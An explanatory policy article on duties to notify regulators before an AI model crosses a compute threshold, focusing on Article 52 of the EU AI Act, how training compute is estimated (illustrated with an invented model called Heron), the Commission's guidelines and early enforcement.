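# Duties to notify authorities before an AI model reaches a regulatory threshold

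## What advance notice is and why a regulator would want it

In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, advance notice is a notification that a developer must give a public authority, before a model meets a threshold, because it expects the model to do so. A threshold is a legally defined level of computation or capability at which duties begin. The main example is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the Act's computation threshold.

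Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that, until recently, officials learned of a new cutting-edge model when the company announced it, or sooner if the company chose to tell them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model that no official knew existed.

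### Training compute and why laws count it

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers as a computer processes a large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (floating point is a format in which computers store numbers). FLOP here counts operations, not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would take about a thousand years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

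Developers have traditionally spent most of their compute on pre-training, a long training run on a large amount of data that gives a model its general abilities. Post-training then specialises or improves the model in shorter rounds, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, although post-training could raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They proposed that laws count only pre-training compute. The AI Act's preamble counts both, which seems safer if post-training's share of compute grows.

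Regulators concerned about harm count operations because compute correlates indirectly with risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, since people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes and will rely on it more heavily. These correlations are loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

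Heim and Koessler still favour using training compute, mostly for practical reasons. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model's design. It rises with the cost of training, so small firms stay outside the rules. Most importantly for advance notice, a developer can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an "initial filter", then test the model more closely to decide what precautions it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a similar approach. Ansari (2026) is more sceptical. He argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but he would still keep the thresholds as a useful pre-screen. He lists the EU threshold as in force and the American one, 10^26 FLOP under an executive order, as revoked.

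### Five points at which a duty can start

The trigger of a duty to notify is the fact that starts it. Lawmakers could choose a trigger that is, from earliest to latest, a decision or plan to train, a forecast that the model will meet the threshold, the start of training, the crossing of the threshold, or a later incident. The choice largely determines the lead time, which is the time between when the authority receives the notice and when the model crosses the threshold.

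Take an invented model, Heron. Its developer plans to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a formula for such a case:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak number of operations per second for each chip, and U the fraction of that peak that the run achieves. With the Commission's example figures for the H100 (989 trillion operations a second, at 50% utilisation), Heron's total is 10,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines offer a second method for some large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the pieces into which text is split). If Heron has 200 billion parameters and trains on 21 trillion tokens, the total is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.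 By either method, Heron will cross the EU threshold, on the 24th day if it trains at a steady pace.

| Trigger | Date for Heron | Lead time if the notice arrives that day |
|---|---|---|
| Decision or plan | 1 March: the board approves the run | 84 days |
| Forecast | 1 April: researchers predict a dangerous capability | 53 days |
| Start of training | 1 May | 23 days |
| Crossing | 24 May: the run passes 10^25 FLOP | 0 days |
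| Incident | 10 October | None; the crossing was 139 days earlier |

On 1 March, an authority could learn who plans to train Heron, how many chips they will use, when training will start and how much compute it will use in total. The authority would know almost nothing about what Heron will be able to do, and the board might still cancel the training run.

During March the developer's researchers train some small versions of Heron and extrapolate from their scores. They predict that the full model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without help, a level that the developer's own safety policy treats as dangerous. From a notice on 1 April the authority would know which kind of danger to prepare for, though only as a prediction. (A forecast of compute needs no such work: once the plan exists, it is a multiplication.)

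When training starts on 1 May, the authority would know that the developer has committed the money and that partly trained copies worth stealing will soon exist. Heron crosses the threshold on 24 May, confirming what had been an estimate. Evaluators could test the unfinished model then, but the results would be out of date by August, because pre-training has more than a month left and post-training will take up July.

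The developer releases Heron on 1 September. On 10 October, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's network. The authority now has evidence of Heron's real-world effects, but too late to protect that hospital. American state laws require developers to report after incidents like this one. The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents as 15 days in California and, from 2027, 72 hours in New York. An incident can also happen before release, while only the developer's own staff use the model.

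An early trigger gives the regulator more time but less information. The choice of trigger also affects how easily a developer can avoid the duty. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that governments notify legislatures about certain military uses of AI, points out that any duty triggered by the notifier's own finding is weak because the notifier can decline to make the finding. The paper proposes attaching the duty to the decision that authorises the activity. The same reasoning applies to Heron. A developer can avoid reporting a capability forecast by never running one, but it cannot rent 10,000 chips without someone approving the rental.

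### What lead time buys

The authority gets 84 days' notice at best. If Heron's developer takes two weeks after the board meeting to send its notice, the authority gets 70 days. If the developer instead sends the notice two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, the authority gets no advance notice.

An authority can use the notice period to find evaluators. For Heron, these are specialists in network intrusion, who need computers to work on and agreed access to the model. The authority can also check security, because Heron's parameters are a file that a thief can copy. Heim and Koessler point out that estimating compute before training lets a developer have strong protection in place during the run. The authority can also ask which tests the developer will run, what result would make it delay, and who inside the company will have access, early enough for the answers to make a difference.

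Advance notice also gives a regulator the chance to intervene before a model that reaches the threshold is released. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in *Recital 112* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that notice helps the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, anticipate the arrival of such models on the market and lets developers start talking to the office early. The recital singles out models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after such a release. *The Closing Window* calls for the information even earlier, before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research.

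How much time an authority should get is negotiable, as a related American scheme shows. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. However, this period ends at a release rather than at the crossing of a threshold, so the developer may have finished the model and be using it internally before the period begins.

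### Notice, incident report and licence

Heron's developer can start training the morning after it sends its notice, because the notice gives the regulator information but leaves the decision with the company. An incident report also gives the regulator information, but about an event that has already happened. A licence is a permission, and the activity is unlawful without it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes licensing as a preventive alternative to penalties after the fact, and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a full approval regime, in which the regulator and the company first prepare a plan for safe and secure training, training begins only after the plan is approved, and a final certification decision comes after training. Under such a regime, the regulator would have to confirm the 1 May date.

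A duty to give notice can lead to licensing. Belfield sees prenotification of training runs as a first step, after which regulators could require risk assessments and eventually preapproval, with a separate authorisation before release. Opponents of licensing therefore have reason to be wary of notice. The drafters of the American order seem to have had this worry in mind, since its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

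A power to stop a model is a separate matter, and in the United States it was still under discussion in late 2026. CNA, in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, describes a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed certain imminent risks. In December, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios. The same threshold can also trigger different duties under different proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which sets its prohibition at 10^25 FLOP, while two others begin licensing or monitoring at that level.

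### Foreseeing compute, predicting capability

Heron's run uses 14.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100. A company plans such a purchase in advance. According to Recital 112, developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold because they allocate compute up front. The Commission accepts a 30% error margin in estimates of training compute, which for Heron gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, all above the threshold.

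A developer's budget doesn't show whether a model will be able to break into networks. Researchers can extrapolate loss fairly smoothly, but Heim and Koessler note that capabilities can jump, or appear to, while loss improves only gradually. Part of the reason is how people measure success. If they count only completed tasks, modest and steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the intrusion about 11% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time.

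It is also hard to establish when a model crosses a capability threshold. Heron might acquire the skill in pre-training, in the July rounds of post-training, or in October, when a customer connects it to better tools. Only a test would reveal the skill, and the test would not show when Heron acquired it. Belfield observes that developers and governments often learn of capabilities only after training, or even after deployment. *The Closing Window* adds that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often miss important capabilities, and that it is difficult to convert a benchmark score into a level of risk. A developer can therefore give notice of a compute crossing by reporting its plans, but notice of a capability crossing requires a judgement on which competent people may differ.

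### False alarms, and notices that come late or never

A duty based on expectation will sometimes produce false alarms, which are notices of crossings that do not happen. Heron's board could cancel in April, or the full model could turn out worse at intrusion than the small versions suggested. An overinclusive threshold causes a different problem, where the model crosses it as predicted but is harmless.

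Either way, the authority receives a notice it did not need, and such notices may become numerous. In an undated count, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models at that scale by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

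The opposite error is a notice that arrives late or not at all. Suppose Heron's developer also plans a smaller model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and near the end of the run decides to extend it by a third. The total rises to almost 1.1 × 10^25, and the authority gets days of notice when it might have had months. A model can also reach the capability level that concerns the regulator while its training compute stays below the threshold. Ansari lists four ways this can happen, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. In his illustration, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts at each answer. The authority would then receive no notice, and the developer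 would have broken no rule on training compute.

Lawmakers can reduce missed notices by setting a lower threshold or an earlier trigger, but they will get more false alarms. If a notice carries no further duties, a false alarm wastes only some paperwork and part of an official's week, while a missed notice loses the regulator all of its lead time. That favours asking for notices early and often. The argument weakens as heavier duties are attached to the notice, and Heim and Koessler accordingly pair crude measures such as compute with the less burdensome requirements. It also weakens if the authority is small, since an office with staff to evaluate ten models a year gains little from 300 notices unless it can tell which ten to evaluate.

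## The EU AI Act's two-week notice duty

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose AI model meets a condition in Article 51. They must do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Article 52(1) also specifies what the notice must contain and allows the Commission to act on a model that nobody has notified it about. The Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

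Article 52(1) requires advance notice only because of the words "or it becomes known that it will be met". Without them, providers would only have to report that a model had already met the condition. The words fit poorly with the rest of the paragraph, and the Commission has had to supply a workable reading in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It has also promised to review them as practice and technology change, so anyone relying on them should check for a later version.

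### Who must notify, and about which models

The duty covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It does not count, for example, models that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. By the same logic, a weather model could pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission.

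According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the following paragraph, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it matches the best in the world. Read literally, Article 52(1) requires a notice, because the model has high-impact capabilities. Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, supports the opposite reading, because it ties the two-week deadline to the "requirements that lead to the presumption". The Commission follows the recital. In its guidelines, it treats a notice as due only when a model crosses or is expected to cross 10^25 FLOP, or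 when a modification of a model with high-impact capabilities itself uses more than a set amount of compute. (The summary on the Commission's web page for Article 52, which has no legal force, still mentions capabilities alongside compute.) On the Commission's reading, this developer owes no notice, although the Commission may on its own initiative designate the model as posing systemic risk.

The provider must notify. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is based. When the duty began to apply in August 2025, the European Commission expected notices even from companies that were still "planning on training" a model with systemic risk, as long as they intended to place it on the EU market. Without this focus on intention, hardly anyone would owe a notice in advance, because a model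 is not on the market months before its release, and the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

### How certain the provider must be

The phrase "it becomes known" does not specify who must know. The provider is the natural candidate, since it has the duty to notify and, according to recital 112, allocates the compute in advance. How certain the provider must be is less clear. Read literally, "known that it will be met" requires near certainty, and a provider could argue that it was never certain before reaching the threshold, because a training run can fail or be cancelled by the board.

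The European Commission sets a lower standard. It considers that a notice may be due before training is complete if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. "Reasonably likely" means that certainty isn't needed, though the Commission doesn't say how high the probability must be. "Can reasonably foresee" covers what the provider was able to work out, whether or not it did so, which means a company cannot postpone its duty by delaying the calculation.

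Good arguments support this reading. Recital 112 bases the provider's knowledge on its planning, and a plan never makes anything certain. If only certainty counted, the words about expected crossings would have almost no effect. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, penalties can apply to negligent as well as intentional breaches, which fits a test of what the provider should have foreseen.

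The main argument against the European Commission's broader reading is that a breach can lead to a large fine. A company facing one could fairly object that the Commission had used non-binding guidelines to stretch a duty beyond its wording. The company could also cite the question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, where the Commission writes that providers must notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". The broader reading still seems more persuasive, mostly because the narrow one would leave the recital without a purpose, but a court might disagree.

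### When the two weeks start

The provider must notify "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest. A provider that already has a finished estimate therefore has little excuse for waiting until the fourteenth day.

The European Commission sets out a procedure for determining when the two-week period starts. The provider should estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, it should closely monitor its actual and expected compute use, during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify if the total has crossed the threshold or is going to.

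This procedure sets the order of events but not their dates, so a company could make its first estimate the evening before training. Heron, for example, crosses the threshold on 24 May. The plan that its board approves on 1 March already contains the number of chips and the number of days, so under the "can reasonably foresee" test the two weeks start that day and the notice is due by 15 March, 70 days before the crossing. If the developer instead makes its first estimate on 30 April, the day before training starts, and the Commission accepts that date as the moment of knowledge, the notice is due by 14 May, ten days before the crossing. The deadline for the same run therefore differs by 60 days depending on what counts as knowing.

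The second sentence of Article 52(1) requires the notice to include the information necessary to show that the relevant requirement "has been met". Heron's developer cannot show this in March, because the model has not yet met the requirement. Applied strictly, the sentence would make an advance notice impossible to complete. The drafters seem to have written it for models that had already crossed the threshold and not adjusted it when they extended the duty to models expected to cross. The Commission addresses the problem implicitly in its guidelines, which cover notices about a model that "meets or will meet" the threshold and ask for the estimate that triggered the notice, so a developer can provide a forecast instead of proof.

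Article 52 does not require the developer to send a second notice when the model crosses the threshold or if it cancels the training run. An office that received Heron's notice in March would have to ask what happened next.

### Estimating the crossing

Take a variant of Heron that has the same 200 billion parameters but trains on 10 trillion tokens, fewer than half as many. By the method based on a model's architecture, the total is

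C ≈ 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold by a fifth, so the provider should notify. But the European Commission allows a 30% error margin, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model may never cross the threshold. Conversely, a provider whose estimate is 8 × 10^24 has no duty to notify yet, but its model could reach 1.04 × 10^25 with an error the Commission regards as normal. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, which is presumably why the Commission wants providers below the threshold to keep monitoring.

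The architecture method gives the size of the total but not the day of the crossing. For that, the provider needs the hardware method. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that peak. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the time they take to reach the threshold is

T = 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

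The whole run takes about 35 days, so the model crosses the threshold in the final week. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, it crosses after 2.9 days and finishes after 3.5. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a provider that trains in a lower-precision format, in which its chips run twice as fast, would halve these times.

If the provider uses its full two weeks, the lead time is T + d − 14 days, where d is the number of days from when the crossing becomes known to the start of the run. A negative result means the notice arrives after the crossing.

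| Chips | Days from start of run to 10^25 FLOP | Lead time if the clock starts with the run | Lead time if the clock starts 30 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.9 | 14.9 days | 44.9 days |
| 20,700 | 14.0 | 0 days | 30.0 days |
| 50,000 | 5.8 | −8.2 days | 21.8 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | −11.1 days | 18.9 days |

If the two weeks started only when the run began, any provider with more than about 20,700 such chips could meet the deadline and still send its notice after crossing the threshold. With 100,000 chips, a notice sent on the last day would arrive eleven days after the crossing, and a week or more after pre-training had ended. The companies with the most hardware would therefore give the least warning, which is a practical reason to date a provider's knowledge that it will cross the threshold from the allocation of compute, as recital 112 suggests, instead of from the start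 of training or an estimate made just before it. The duty to notify "without delay" also helps, but nobody knows how many days it would take off the two weeks.

### A model that crosses only in post-training

The calculation so far covers only pre-training, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded synthetic data counts too. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and the training of reward models, which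 score another model's answers. They can also leave out the training of a parent model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation).

These rules can determine whether a provider owes a notice. Suppose our 200-billion-parameter model trains on only 7.5 trillion tokens. Pre-training uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The developer then uses the model to generate 2.5 trillion tokens of worked solutions to problems and fine-tunes it on the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on it.

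| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating 2.5 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning on 0.25 trillion tokens | 0.3 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The model crosses the threshold when fine-tuning begins. A provider that counted only the solutions it kept would calculate 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and would not send a notice.

If the developer planned this post-training from the beginning, its estimate before pre-training should have been 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and it should have notified the Commission before the run or shortly after it started. Often, though, a developer decides on post-training after seeing how the pre-trained model performs, and only then learns that the model will cross the threshold. With 10,000 chips at the same speed as before, generating the solutions takes just under three days. If work starts the morning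 after the decision, the model crosses about four days after the decision, and a notice on the fourteenth day arrives ten days after the crossing. A small cluster, like a large one, can therefore take a model past the threshold before the notice is due if the model is already close to it.

Post-training can also continue after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run and includes later development by the same provider, even once customers are using it. A provider that keeps improving a released model could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP a year after launch, and under the guidelines it should watch for this. The provider might argue that compute spent after deployment does not count, because Recital 111, on how to count compute, refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment".

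### What the Commission learns from a notice

The European Commission asks the provider to report its estimate of training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (the guidelines' example is 2.3 × 10^25), and to describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations.

The AI Office learns little from these two items, which do not include the training start date, the number of chips, site security or the planned release date. An official could not tell from a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP alone whether the crossing was 29 days away, three days away or already past. A provider that uses the hardware method would reveal more, since its description should cover the number of chips and the duration of the run, but one that multiplies parameters by tokens would reveal nothing about timing. The AI Office does encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, and most of what it needs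 to prepare for a particular model would have to come from those conversations. The office does at least learn from the notice whom to contact. The notice also starts a separate four-week deadline under the EU Code of Practice for providers that have signed it.

According to the Commission, the Act's heavier obligations, to assess and reduce systemic risk, start when the model meets the condition, even if the developer gives notice earlier. Heron's developer therefore gets no legal relief from staying silent between March and May, and gives up only some confidentiality by notifying.

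### Arguing that the model is harmless

Under Article 52(2), the provider may use its notice to argue that its model, despite meeting the requirement, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The model often won't exist yet, so the European Commission accepts forecasts. The provider should describe the capabilities that the model has or is expected to have, and can predict benchmark results by extrapolating from smaller models. A provider that contests its classification ends up telling the Commission far more than one that accepts it, because the Commission also strongly advises it to disclose the architecture, the number of parameters, how it selected its training data, the tools the model will use and anything else that bears on capability.

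The burden of proof is on the provider, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider cannot rebut the presumption with safeguards, such as a promise to filter dangerous requests, because the Commission regards such a model as one that poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep reducing. A provider's case can improve over time, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP had a weak case when few others were that large, and its case improves every time the leading developers train a larger model.

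Contesting a model's classification does not suspend any obligations. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of the systemic-risk obligations from the day it learns of the decision. It must notify the Commission again if there is a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, or if "it becomes known that there will be" one. For example, a provider might win its exemption with a forecast that the finished model will solve 40% of the problems on a difficult benchmark. If the model already solves 55% halfway through training, the provider should notify the Commission straight away, without waiting for training to end. This second duty to give advance notice gets less attention than the two-week rule, but it is the only one in the guidelines that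 a change in expected capability can trigger. It applies only to providers that have obtained an exemption.

### If the provider stays silent

The European Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk when its provider has failed to notify. The Commission distinguishes this from designation under Article 52(4), where no one has broken a rule but the Commission concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider designated under Article 52(4) has to comply from the day the Commission informs it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months. By contrast, a provider that failed to notify is subject to the obligations from the moment its model met the condition. If Heron's developer fails to notify and the Commission designates the model in November,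 the developer will have been in breach of any systemic-risk obligation it neglected since 24 May.

Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

These penalties are harder to apply to providers that notify late than to those that never notify. If Heron's developer notifies on 1 June, a week after the model crosses the threshold, the notice is still within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that, more than two weeks before sending the notice, the developer knew or could have foreseen that the model would cross the threshold. The Commission could probably prove this easily with board minutes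 and chip contracts, but it would have to request them.

The Commission must also find out that the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has launched several tools for people and businesses to report problems. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build a model into their own products. Downstream providers can usually complain only about a model they have already received. Of these routes, the whistleblower tool seems the most likely to alert the Commission to a model still in training.

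### Notices and enforcement so far

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The first deadline was two weeks later, on 16 August 2025, for companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could designate models from 2 August 2025, but its power to fine providers of general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirms. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. It governs how the Commission gains access to a model for evaluation and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

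It is not publicly clear how many notices the European Commission has received. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission states that the AI Office has "received information" and held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, but it gives no number and does not specify how much of that information came in notices under Article 52.

Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list has surfaced in news coverage. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a list could be on an official web page without being reported in the news. It is even weaker evidence that the Commission has received no notices, since providers send those in confidence. Many models already exceed 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, and a first deadline passed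 in August 2025, so it would be surprising if the Commission had received none.

The AI Office appears to keep at least a working list of models with systemic risk, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations. To send those questions, the office must have had some view of which models belonged in the class, whether from notices, the compliance dialogues or its own estimates.

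The best-supported date for when the office sent these requests is 24 August, given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already been sent them. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), she published it on the weekend before the Commission's statement of Tuesday 1 September, so on 29 or 30 August.

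The requests mainly concerned the safety and security of models and their compliance with copyright rules. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues with the office. The Commission at first named no recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions a question about whether a provider had given notice of a model on time. But Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, the step that would lead to a notice.

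A request for information is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October and that the requests do not in themselves establish a breach. The Commission describes technical dialogue as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It would therefore probably contact a provider that notified a few days late before fining it. None of the accounts reports a fine or a designation for a missed notice.

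### Whether the threshold will change

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are secondary laws that amend technical parts of the Act, when needed to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. The Commission can change the figure of 10^25 FLOP and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the original figure. We found no later delegated act changing it, though we may have missed one.

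In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

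The AI Office has to read these notices, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. If tens of providers notify in a year, and some attach forecasts and arguments that the office must answer with a reasoned decision, handling the notices could take up much of the time that early warning was supposed to provide. A higher threshold would reduce the load, but it would also exempt providers of smaller models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and the Commission would then have to find and designate those models itself.

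A delegated act that added a capability benchmark would change the duty more. A new model could then meet the requirement either by crossing 10^25 FLOP or by reaching a certain score. A provider would have to give notice within two weeks of being able to foresee that its model would reach that score, and scores are much harder to predict than compute.

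## Forecasts of future capability in the EU Code of Practice

A compute threshold gives useful warning only if dangerous models take a great deal of compute to train, and critics argue that the amount needed is falling. A developer can make a model more capable while staying under 10^25 FLOP by using better algorithms, improving the model after pre-training, training a small model on the output of a large one, or letting the model compute for longer when people use it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, partly addresses this problem by committing signatories to estimate when they will have models at new levels of dangerous capability.

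### How models gain capability below the threshold

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from people who support compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Their co-author Heim also co-wrote the 2024 paper in favour of thresholds. The study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, announced on 14 October. The opinions in them are the experts' own and not the Commission's.

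A small amount of post-training compute can make a model much more capable. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% of its pre-training compute, which was typical. The Chinese company DeepSeek then spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and the model's reasoning improved out of proportion to the compute used. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier, and warn that R1 is a single case. The AI Act counts post-training compute, but a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training could receive post-training in R1's proportion and finish at about 8.8 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

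Good synthetic data can also make up for a model's small size. On GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. Both scores fall short of 80%, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many fields. But a small model can evidently come close to a much larger one at a narrow task, which is a concern if that task is dangerous.

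The EU's counting rules make this easier, because a provider that distills a model can leave out the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose Heron's developer uses the 200-billion-parameter Heron to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on those and 4 trillion ordinary tokens. Generating the solutions takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training takes 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold, although it was trained on the output of a model that took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

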